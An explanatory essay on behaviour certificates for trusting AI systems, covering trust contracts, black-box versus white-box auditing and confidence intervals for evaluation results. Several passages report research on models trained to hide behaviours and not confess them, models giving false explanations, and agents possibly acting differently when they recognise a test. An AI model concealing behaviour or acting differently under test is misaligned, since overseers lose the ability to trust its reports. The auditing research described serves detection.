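# Behaviour certificates for AI: making them correct, relevant and understandable to non-experts

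## What a behaviour certificate is

A behaviour certificate is evidence about how an AI system behaves, together with the conclusion someone draws from it. Max Shen proposed the term in *Trust in AI* (2022). He wanted to work out how people can decide what to trust a machine-learning system with, and he urged the field to make certificates more correct, relevant and understandable. Many people who need this evidence have no training in machine learning. They may be choosing a chatbot, or using one that a bank or government office chose for them, and often they have only a percentage or a badge to judge it by.

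In an invented example, a public office runs an assistant that answers questions about deadlines for official forms, such as those for renewing a permit or appealing against a tax bill. The label "98% accurate" appears beside the question box. A woman with an appeal to file asks for the deadline and gets a date. She can put it in her calendar, or ring the office and wait on hold to check. The 98% comes from a test in which the office asked the assistant 600 questions and found that 12 of the answers were wrong.

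In a similar real case, Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy "across all topics" for an assistant that answers questions from the British government's published guidance. A real chatbot has also given wrong deadlines. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude answered a question about voting in Michigan with registration deadlines later than the real ones. A voter who believed it could have missed the chance to register.

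### Evidence and conclusion

Shen defines a certificate as a pair, (evidence, conclusion). "98% accurate" is a conclusion without its evidence. In a full certificate, the evidence could be that the assistant answered 588 of 600 test questions correctly, and the conclusion that it will therefore answer about 98% of questions like these correctly.

Some certificates come from running the finished model on a new input, and Shen calls these interactive. In one of his examples, someone rotates a training image that the model classifies correctly and finds that the model now gets it wrong. They conclude that rotating an image can change the model's answer, and that the model will probably misclassify rotated versions of other images. The single failure is enough to establish the first claim, but the second is a prediction about images that nobody has tested.

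Non-interactive certificates rely only on how developers designed and trained the model. Another of Shen's examples is a model built from self-attention layers, which compare every item in the input with every other item. Such models normally also receive markers for each item's position, but this one receives none, and it averages the results at the end. Algebra is enough to show that shuffling the input never changes the output of any model with this design, because nothing in the computation carries the order of the items. Interactive certificates, such as the deadline test, tend to be shorter-lived because people make them for one model and one problem, then discard them.

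Shen's behaviour certificates can be unfavourable, as with the rotated image, or weak, even though the word "certificate" ordinarily implies approval. In one of his examples, the evidence is that developers trained an image classifier on rotated and recoloured pictures, and the conclusion is that it treats such pictures much as it treats the originals. Such training makes this behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

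### The trust contract

The woman with the appeal wants one date from the assistant and has no interest in its behaviour in general. Shen represents such a need as a trust contract, a statement of what a user relies on the system to do. He took the underlying idea from Jacovi and colleagues' *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which credits the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. Jacovi and colleagues held that all trust between people and AI is trust in some contract, and that any discussion of that trust has to make the contract explicit.

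Shen's contribution was to write the contract down mathematically. He treats an AI system as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs. A contract then has three parts:

- a data distribution *D*, meaning the inputs that the system will meet and how often it will meet each kind;
- a set of tasks *T*, each of which runs *f* on some inputs and measures something about the result, such as the share of wrong dates, the response time or a gap in quality between groups of users;
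- a success function *S*, which looks at those measurements and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

With *B* standing for all the behaviour certificates that a person has to hand, and the notation slightly simplified, the quantity that matters is

P( *S*(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B* )

Shen uses the term "contractual trustworthiness score" for how likely it is, given this evidence, that the system will do what a person needs it to do. He describes this likelihood as subjective, so two sensible people may read the same certificates and reach different scores.

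The score is easy to confuse with the accuracy figure, but it also depends on the contract, so it can change even when the assistant and the evidence stay the same. Suppose the assistant really does get 2% of dates wrong, its errors are independent, and everyone asks the same sorts of question as the test. A user who needs one right date has a 98% chance of getting it. A user who needs three right dates has a 0.98³ chance, or about 94%. If an adviser at a charity asks 200 questions a year and her contract allows no wrong dates, her chance is about 2%. If she checks every date anyway and only needs 95% of them to be right, her chance is above 99%.

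Published figures also depend on a success function, which readers may not notice. Assessors at Government Digital Service apply a strict one, counting an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content, so an answer that covers half of the question fails. The team also reports that GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions that got an answer, then about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate one, and the lower figure is the relevant one for a user who counts an unanswered question as a failure. The voting study that NPR covered, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, also gives two error rates, and neither is the true one because they count different things. Of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics, 13.9% were inaccurate or outdated, while 5.9% contained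 an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

Some aims for AI, such as "behaves ethically", are hard to write as a computation on a model's outputs. Shen admits this, but he thinks people should work at defining such aims instead of giving up on measuring them. Deadlines are an easy case because each question has an official answer, but a correct answer can still fail the person who asked. *Government launches AI chatbot*, from the British consumer group Which?, gives an example about tax. If you ask the government's chatbot whether you start paying tax when you earn £12,570 a year, it answers no. That is correct, because tax starts on the next penny, but it could mislead somebody who wanted to know when deductions begin.

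A high score isn't enough to decide what to do, either. Shen expects a serious use of AI to need many contracts, such as one for accuracy and another for fairness. People then have to weigh the scores against the harm a failure would do and decide how much of the work to leave to the machine. The woman with the appeal might reasonably phone even if the score is 98%, because a missed deadline may be impossible to undo and a call takes only twenty minutes.

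### Testing on the contract, or on something like it

How well a certificate can support the score depends on whether anyone can test the system on the contract itself. Testers can measure performance directly if the tasks are clearly defined and they have plenty of independent samples of the inputs that the user will supply. Shen calls this estimation, in the statistical sense of working out a property of a population from a sample, and more samples mean smaller error bars. If testers can't get those inputs before release, or the tasks aren't clearly defined, they have to rely on inference, which means running the system on substitutes and reasoning from the results to the contract.

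Suppose the office drew its 600 questions at random from those that people typed into the assistant last month, and checked every date against the official calendar. The test then estimates how often the assistant will give next month's users a wrong date, as long as neither the questions nor the assistant changes much. Suppose instead that staff wrote the 600 questions themselves and gave each form its full official title. If the assistant still gets 12 wrong out of 600, the reader has to infer that it does equally well with people who misremember the title and forget to say which year they mean.

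An office with no test of its own might quote the underlying language model's score on a public benchmark. For example, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how language models handle citizens' queries. Relying on such a score requires a longer inference, from the benchmark's questions to the office's own forms, and from the language model alone to the assistant built around it.

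Shen advises estimating wherever possible. He adds that people should start pessimistic about what a model can do because of shortcut learning, in which models learn rules of thumb that work well on their training data and fail elsewhere. This warning matters most for inference, where the test and the use differ most.

In practice, estimation and inference overlap. For the second GOV.UK Chat pilot, Government Digital Service gave 641 people a test version of the GOV.UK app. They asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were in scope. This gives an estimate, from a decent sample, of how the assistant performs for people like those 641. The plan was then to open the assistant to every user of the app, and anyone who applies the pilot's results to all those users is inferring that they ask similar questions.

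The system tested can also be a substitute for the one people use. In the voting study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of the questions. A spokesperson for Anthropic told NPR that the researchers had done part of their work through the programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the programming interface with those from the public website and found them similar. In Shen's notation, they were arguing about whether *f*, the function the researchers tested, was the one that voters use.

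The same difficulty arises when a system changes over time. Shen assumes that *f* is fixed, so the same input always gives the same output if any randomness is counted as part of the input. That is reasonable for a program that nobody changes, but the Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat so that it can move to new language models as they come out. Each move produces a new *f*, and the old test results are then evidence about the previous one.

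### Correctness, relevance and understandability

Shen grades certificates on three qualities. Correctness is how well the conclusion follows from the evidence. Relevance is how closely the certified behaviour matches the reader's trust contract. Understandability is whether a reader can see that the evidence is true, follow the step from it to the conclusion, and tell what the conclusion implies about the system's behaviour.

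A certificate can be correct without being relevant to the people who use it. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's notice *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado advertised a detector that could tell AI-generated text from human writing with over 98 percent accuracy, across all types of AI-generated text. The Commission alleged that the detector's model had learned to classify only academic writing accurately, while customers were submitting marketing copy. In testing, the model was around 53 percent accurate on non-academic AI-generated text, close to a coin toss. Good results on academic writing would not support a claim about all text, so the fault is one of correctness. Workado could have fixed it by claiming accuracy on academic text only, if it had the evidence, but the certificate would then have had almost no relevance to its marketing customers.

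It is easy to make a certificate correct if it claims very little. "Twelve of these 600 answers were wrong" is beyond dispute, but it is no use to the woman with the appeal unless she has reason to think her question is like the 600 that were tested.

Shen suggests scoring each quality from 1 to 5, and he gives two worked examples:

| Certificate | Correctness | Relevance | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
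| Mathematical proof about a model | 5 | 1–2 | 1–2 (for laypeople) |
| Held-out validation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In held-out validation, developers set aside part of their data before training and test the model on it afterwards. Proofs can score well on correctness but poorly on understandability and relevance. For example, the proof that shuffling the input leaves the output unchanged is certain, but few laypeople could check it and hardly anyone's decision depends on it.

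The scores are illustrations, and Shen gives no rubric for telling a 3 from a 4. Scores for relevance and understandability also mean little without a named reader. A held-out test deserves a 4 for relevance only if the reader's inputs resemble the held-out data, and Workado's customers would have had reason to score such a test much lower. The scale is still useful as a checklist, because it stops people from accepting a high score for rigour in place of relevance and understandability.

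To make certificates understandable, Shen recommends writing most of them twice, once in technical language for developers and once in plain language for everybody else, because plain wording tends to be ambiguous to experts. For the deadline assistant, the technical version might state where the 600 questions came from, when the test took place and how the office graded partly right answers. The plain version might read: "In our test, 12 of 600 answers gave a wrong date. Check yours on the form's own page."

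### Lawyers and juries

Shen wants developers to write these certificates. Writing a good one requires knowledge of both machine learning and the subject area, and users may not know where to begin, even if they can see how the model works inside. He argues that effort should go into understandable certificates before interpretable models. He compares this to a trial, where lawyers use their knowledge of the law to set out the evidence and the jury reaches its own conclusion from it. Likewise, the office designs the test and presents the result, and the woman decides whether it is good enough for her appeal.

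The comparison is a little generous to the developer. A jury hears two sides, and a judge keeps some evidence out, but the woman hears only from the office that runs the assistant, which also chose what to show her. Shen partly addresses this by telling developers to present weaknesses along with strengths, and to aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system performs, rather than the greatest possible trust. He would also give users more chance to try systems for themselves. The woman could ask the assistant for three deadlines she already knows. She would learn a good deal if it got one wrong, though three right answers wouldn't prove much.

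### Other certificates for AI

Several recent proposals use the word "certificate" to mean something else, mostly in work on AI agents, which are systems that produce text and also take actions such as opening files or sending email.

Of the related ideas, the "behavior certificate" in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) has the closest name but the most different meaning. In this security framework, the certificate lists what an agent has permission to do, such as which tools it may call and which files it may read or write. Wallarm's *Behavior Cert*, the documentation for a security product built on A2AS, describes a signed declaration of what an agent is intended to do. The product monitors the running agent and flags any departure from the declaration. It can also draft the declaration from the agent's recent activity, for a person to review and sign. A file like this for the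 deadline assistant might let it read the calendar of forms and forbid it to send email, but the assistant could follow all these rules and still give out wrong dates.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes credentials that an agent shows to the people, companies and other agents it deals with. It compares them to the certificates that websites use to show browsers that they own their domains. A credential might cover which tools an agent can use, how it handles sensitive information or how much autonomy it has. The claims might come from a user, the company that deploys the agent or an outside auditor.

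Such a credential can come close to Shen's sense. A sample credential in *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for checking the identity of AI agents, contains a score of 0.785 out of 1 on a set of agent tests, separate scores for planning and tool use, a link to the full report and a digital fingerprint of the test data. This is fairly well-documented behavioural evidence. The issuer's signature shows who vouched for the score and that nobody has altered it since. The other party still has to decide whether 0.785 is good enough for a given job.

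Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose autonomy certificates in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Each certificate sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, on a five-level scale that runs from the user directing all the work to the user only observing. A developer submits the agent with evidence of how it involves its user, and an outside body runs its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer changes the agent's tools or setting, the certificate can lapse and the developer has to renew it. Like Shen's pairs, the procedure has evidence and a conclusion, but the conclusion is about how much the agent does without its user. An assistant that only responds to questions would be at or near the bottom of the scale even if it got many dates wrong.

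Shen's term is rare. Leike and colleagues used a similar one, "safety certificates", in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) for artifacts they hoped developers would one day produce that could convince a third party to trust their systems. Most things that serve this purpose today have other names. A model card is a short document in which developers summarise what they know about a model, and Shen suggests using model cards to present certificates. Test reports usually contain both halves of the pair. A label reduces several results to a few grades, and a seal gives only the verdict. The blog post about GOV.UK Chat is also a behaviour certificate, though it isn't called one. Which? passed its conclusion on to consumers, reporting that the system scored 90% in final testing and that some responses may therefore contain omissions, and reminding them to check the linked guidance.

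A regulator can ask for a claim and its evidence without calling them a behaviour certificate. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The proposed order the FTC published for comment also required the company to post a description of that evidence on its product pages within a day of making the claim.

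## Why certify behaviour instead of explaining the model

Shen argues that trust in an AI system doesn't require an explanation of how it works inside. Many people who write about AI think it does. He quotes a 2018 editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that called interpretability, the effort to supply such explanations, "a necessary first step" for trust. Some of his best counterexamples come from medicine. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. People with a new pacemaker check their own pulse at first, then gradually learn to trust the device.

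His argument has four premises:

1. To trust an AI system is to expect it to fulfil a contract about its behaviour.
2. Evidence about behaviour is what bears on that expectation.
3. Anyone who can run the system at will can gather such evidence, so nobody needs to see inside.
4. Explanations of a system's inner workings can mislead, and using them takes expertise.

He concludes that developers who have to choose should make their certificates understandable before their models.

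### Four levels of access

The third premise depends on what Shen calls a ladder, which ranks people by how much access they have to a system. Applied to the deadline assistant, it looks like this:

| Level | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know the system exists | A man whose letter the office sorts with software he has never heard of |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only a little | The woman with the appeal, typing in a few questions |
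| 2 | Can run it at will but can't see inside | Office staff asking it 600 test questions |
| 3 | Can run it and understand how it reaches its answers | A researcher who can trace how it picks a date |

Having a copy of the model isn't enough for level 3. For a large language model, that copy is a file of billions of numbers, and working out what they do is a research problem.

Shen proves that level 2 is enough to judge whether a system will fulfil a contract. People make that judgement by estimating or inferring how the system will perform, and it is enough to run the system on any inputs and measure any task. Level 2 allows both by definition. Level 3 adds only insight into the system's workings, so it isn't necessary.

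He also argues the converse, that on many real problems insight into a system cannot replace running it. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test a long one, and nobody can work out how some programs behave without running them. He is generalising from practice, and he accepts that reading can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports him, arguing that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, because this gives concrete evidence about the actual system.

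### Trust in a tool and trust in its owner

Expecting the assistant to get a date right is a weak definition of trust, because a user could expect this for any reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One of the paper's examples of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right, but she would trust the system just as much if the model got worse. The paper suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

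Shen borrows the phrase "unwarranted trust" but uses it for a mismatch between how much people trust a system and how well it performs. Suppose the woman trusts the assistant because of the government crest on the page, and it happens to deserve her trust. Shen would not object, but Jacovi and colleagues would call her trust unwarranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The causal definition sets a useful standard for certificates. A "98% accurate" label can warrant trust only if the office would change it when the assistant got worse. An old figure that nobody has rechecked fails this standard even if it happens to still be true.

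Shen also separates trust in a tool from trust in the people who deploy it. He regards an AI system as a tool with no moral agency, so questions of goodwill and integrity apply only to people. When an office offers an assistant to the public, the office has to trust the assistant, and the woman has to trust both. He compares this to two countries that may agree that each other's nuclear missiles work and still worry about how the other will use them. The assistant could have excellent test results while the office pushes people towards it mainly to save on phone staff, and no accuracy figure would show that.

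The first premise also leaves out some good reasons for wanting an explanation. US lenders must identify the main factors when they refuse credit, as Shen acknowledges. A refused applicant wants to know what to dispute or change, and evidence that the lender's model is usually right doesn't help with that.

### Contracts that nobody can write down

The second premise works best when people can say what behaviour they want, which is harder for fairness. Jacovi and colleagues mention three formal measures: individual fairness (similar people get similar treatment), demographic parity (each group gets favourable decisions at the same rate) and equalised error rates. They say each captures a different aspect of fairness and no system can satisfy them all. If the office chose equal error rates, it might find that the assistant gets 2% of dates wrong for both native and non-native speakers, but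 the assistant could still refuse far more of the non-native speakers' questions.

Shen concedes that looking inside a model can help here, since someone may see that it reasons unfairly before working out which definition of fairness it violates. He still prefers that developers define the contract first and then build the model to fit it. That is sound advice for developers, but the public usually encounters finished systems for which nobody has written a contract.

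*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) gives a practical reason to examine a model's internals, as white-box methods do. It audits models using steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that strengthen or weaken a concept inside the model. This method often indicated substantial bias in models that had seemed nearly unbiased when auditors only varied the input. Varying the input differently then showed that the bias risk was real. The bias did appear in behaviour, as Shen would expect, but the first behavioural test had missed it.

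### How far testing from outside can go

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested black-box auditing under nearly ideal conditions. They trained models on stroke patients' records to predict outcomes such as death within six months. Each model was fixed, took 25 inputs and had no memory. Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and mixed these with 8 clean models. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. For two clean models, Liu and Yang also gave the auditor access to the internals, but this barely improved its description of what the models computed.

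The auditor also reported many problems that were minor or didn't exist. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Liu and Yang could separate the good reports from the bad by running the model again, which supports Shen's position.

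Language models are harder to audit because they accept almost any text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator had ten guesses at what each model was hiding. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat, and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which had a second model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse overall, though they helped with some models. The result favours black-box methods, but even the best one missed the hidden behaviour in about four runs out of ten.

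Tools that examine a model's internals may help most when the model doesn't truthfully explain its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make decisions by hidden rules, then had an AI agent predict each model's decisions after seeing ten examples. If a model had learned to state its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. If it gave no explanation or a false one, tools that trace which inputs most affect the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Other internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

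*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against relying on testing from outside. Nobody can try every input, so the result depends on auditors' guesses about which ones matter. Auditors also can't tell whether a safe answer comes from the model itself or from a filter behind it. A developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. If auditors knew that the deadline assistant's source documents dated from last December, they would know to ask about deadlines that changed in January.

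*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats part of this problem mathematically. If a model misbehaves under a condition that occurs in a fraction *ε* of test inputs, testers who run *m* tests can expect to meet that condition about *mε* times. When *mε* is around one or less, black-box testing can't determine how the model will behave for users who meet the condition more often. For example, if one test question in 1,000 concerns the forms of someone who has died, a test of 600 questions has a 55% chance of including none, unless staff think to add some deliberately.

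How much this weakens Shen's claim depends on the contract. A user who can accept a small share of ordinary mistakes needs a test on ordinary questions, and level 2 access is enough for that. If the contract requires that the assistant never reveal another person's case, testers have to search for an input that may be one in a billion. Level 2 access is then enough only for someone with unlimited time. Shen acknowledges that the effort can be enormous in practice, but his proof doesn't account for it. Developers also benefit from the idea that testing is enough. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code.

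### Agents with memory and tools

Shen's proof models a system as a fixed function, which has no memory of its own. An agent can still be modelled this way if the input includes everything in its memory and everything its tools return.

The proof then still holds, but the system becomes much harder to run at will. Suppose the office lets the assistant remember past conversations and look up a live calendar of forms. To repeat the woman's question exactly, a tester would need her earlier conversations and the calendar as it stood that morning. If the assistant can also file appeals, every test run on the real system would file one. The tester would have to build a mock filing system, and the assistant might behave differently if it recognised the test. So testers of agents often have to infer how the real system behaves from tests on substitutes.

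### Showing where a model will fail

Shen thinks evidence from inside a model is especially good for what he calls negative behaviour certificates, which show where the model will fail. In his example, analysts examine an image classifier and find that it uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, because spoons were common in the training pictures labelled "chocolate sauce". They can conclude that it will probably label a picture of a spoon alone "chocolate sauce", and miss the sauce when there is no spoon.

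Explanations of a model are more useful for predicting errors than for predicting success. Analysts who find a single bad rule can predict errors wherever the model applies it. To predict success, they would need to know that nothing else in the model interferes, and Shen argues that even dozens of signs that a model has learned the right things can't replace a test.

A certificate of failure can help a non-expert more than an average. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, but whose explanation shows which kinds of case it gets right, so a user can rely on it for those cases. Similarly, if all 12 of the deadline assistant's wrong answers concerned last year's forms, the woman would learn much more from a warning about those forms than from "98% accurate".

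Testers can also find such patterns without looking inside. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that misread a short piece of code for generating random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. They also tried three tools that read a model's internals, and none helped an AI agent predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. They did not let the agent run the changed prompts, because that would have given it the answer.

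Internal evidence can be more useful for finding the cause of a fault. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs inside the model that it had misidentified the user as a native Russian speaker. These signs led them to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Users could see the problem, but the developers needed to find the cause to fix it.

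### Explanations in plain English

That discovery came from a tool whose output anyone can read. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes another's internal numbers in English, and a third model tries to recover the numbers from the description. Training rewards descriptions that let the third model recover the numbers closely. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which auditors uncovered a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

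Non-experts may be able to read such descriptions, but they still have to decide whether to trust them. Shen warns that every explanation creates this second trust problem, in addition to the question of whether to trust the model. Anthropic says its tool sometimes invents details, and in one case the tool reported a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the method never checks whether a description is true. A description can pick out the right numbers while misdescribing what they do, just as a library shelf mark leads you to the right book without telling you what is in it. They fear that regulators will treat the descriptions as testimony, or take the absence of a worrying description as proof that nothing is wrong.

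Better training helps somewhat. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims by rewarding true statements in a short final phase of training. Doing this throughout a long training run made the descriptions vague.

Researchers may also get better at reading models directly. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, when positive and negative signals are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi discusses this estimate and thinks the work is important, but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon.

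### What a non-expert can use

Even if researchers could trace exactly how the assistant picks a date, the woman with the appeal couldn't do much with the trace. According to Jacovi and colleagues, people gain trust from seeing a system's reasoning only if they already have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. For a task that takes expert knowledge, even a simple and fully visible model won't help a layperson. Somebody has to turn the trace into a statement about dates, such as "it often gives last year's deadline for tax appeals". She can act on that and check it with a question or two. So Shen is right about what to give her, though the experts who write the statement may need to see more than he supposed.

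They should also tell her what access they had, since Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing this. Access varies widely. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors access to some internal resources, such as source code and training data, though thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complains that this is nothing like what an employee can see. For the deadline assistant, the testers could write: "The testers used the public page. They did not see the software or the documents behind it." This tells a reader without technical training that the test is better evidence about ordinary questions than about hidden faults.

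## Correctness: how much a set of tests can show

A certificate can be incorrect even when its evidence is true, because its conclusion may claim more than the evidence supports. The office's 12 errors in 600 questions don't show that the assistant gets exactly 2% of such questions wrong, because another 600 questions could easily have produced 8 errors or 17.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two figures that people often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the wider set of similar questions. The office measured benchmark accuracy, but the woman with the appeal needs to know the generalized accuracy, because her question probably wasn't in the test.

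### From 12 errors to a range

A confidence interval is a range that testers compute from a sample, using a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. One method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, excludes the error rates that would make the test result too surprising.

Suppose the assistant really gets 3% of questions wrong. About 9% of tests like this one would then turn up 12 errors or fewer, which is unusual but believable, so 3% stays in the range. At a true rate of 3.5%, only about 2.5% of tests would do so, and the method puts the upper end there. The lower end is about 1.0%, the rate at which 2.5% of tests would turn up 12 errors or more. In symbols, with *X* for the number of errors in 600 questions:

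P( *X* ≤ 12 | error rate = upper end ) = 0.025

P( *X* ≥ 12 | error rate = lower end ) = 0.025

This gives a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.5%. The 95% means that if many offices ran such tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate.

The bare figure of 98% hides how much the width depends on the size of the test:

| Wrong answers | Accuracy in the test | 95% interval for the error rate |
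|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 98% | 0.05% to 10.7% |
| 12 of 600 | 98% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| 60 of 3,000 | 98% | 1.5% to 2.6% |

Such intervals are routine in other sciences, but people who test language models adopted them late. Miller (2024) set out the formulas for them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He noted that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, had popularised intervals for its ratings, while ordinary question-and-answer tests rarely had them. His basic formula for the standard error, which measures how much a score varies from sample to sample, is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* the number of questions. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For the deadline assistant's error rate, this gives an interval of 0.9% to 3.1%.

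The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the shortcut's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a system makes no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the system perfect. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which for the deadline assistant is 1.1% to 3.5%, or a Bayesian interval. It considers Clopper-Pearson too cautious, but in a certificate it is better for an interval to be slightly too wide than too narrow.

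Official advice now favours reporting uncertainty. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to give standard errors or intervals with their results. It represents work by nine countries and the European Union. Many evaluators still don't report uncertainty. A survey of more than 400 papers presenting benchmarks, cited in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), found that only 16% reported any statistics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

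### A test with no errors

Suppose the office corrects some faults and asks 300 new questions, and every answer is right. If the true error rate were 1%, each answer would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of 300 right answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after a perfect score on 300 questions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

In general, the upper bound is the rate *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal 0.05, which is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is one-sided because there is no lower limit to estimate, so the whole 5% goes to the upper limit. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval keeps only 2.5% for the upper limit, which would raise it to 1.2%.

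With an error rate of 1%, somebody who asks 30 separate questions a year would have a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.99³⁰). To lower the bound to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 right answers and no wrong ones. A single error among them would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

### Questions that fail together

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the office picked 50 forms at random and asked about each in 12 different wordings, and that all 12 errors concerned one form because the assistant's source documents gave the wrong date for it. The office has in effect found one bad form in 50, so the interval is 0.05% to 10.7%, the same as for one error in 50 independent questions.

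Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests. These add a term to the usual formula for each pair of questions in the same group, which makes the standard error larger if answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. In the example, it rises from 0.6 percentage points to 2.0. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a real reading test with many questions about each passage, but added only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

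Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives unreliable intervals when data are scarce. For the 50 forms, it would produce a range that extends below zero. Counting forms instead of questions is cruder but works here. If the office has only 50 forms in total, though, it has tested them all, so the wide interval no longer applies and the office can correct the one form that is wrong.

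### Answers that change between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these statistics, one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but the International Network warns that some variation remains even at zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Miller advises against changing this setting just to make scores more consistent, since the model may then behave differently from the one people use.

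Miller suggests asking each question several times and averaging its results. If the office asks its 600 questions five times each, it has 3,000 answers but still only 600 questions, so an interval based on 3,000 would be too narrow. In one of his examples, where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds in that example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

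Repeated runs also show what kind of errors a system makes. The assistant could score 98% because it always gets the same 12 questions wrong, or because it gets each question wrong one time in 50. The woman could catch an occasional error by asking twice, but not a consistent one. In a similar example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of puzzles, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for puzzles about tables than for puzzles about formal logic.

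### When a model marks the answers

The office can check dates against an official calendar, but many kinds of answer have no such key. Testers then often use another language model as a judge, and it makes mistakes of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity *q*₁, the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If it accepts a share *p* of all the answers, they estimate the true accuracy as

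(*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

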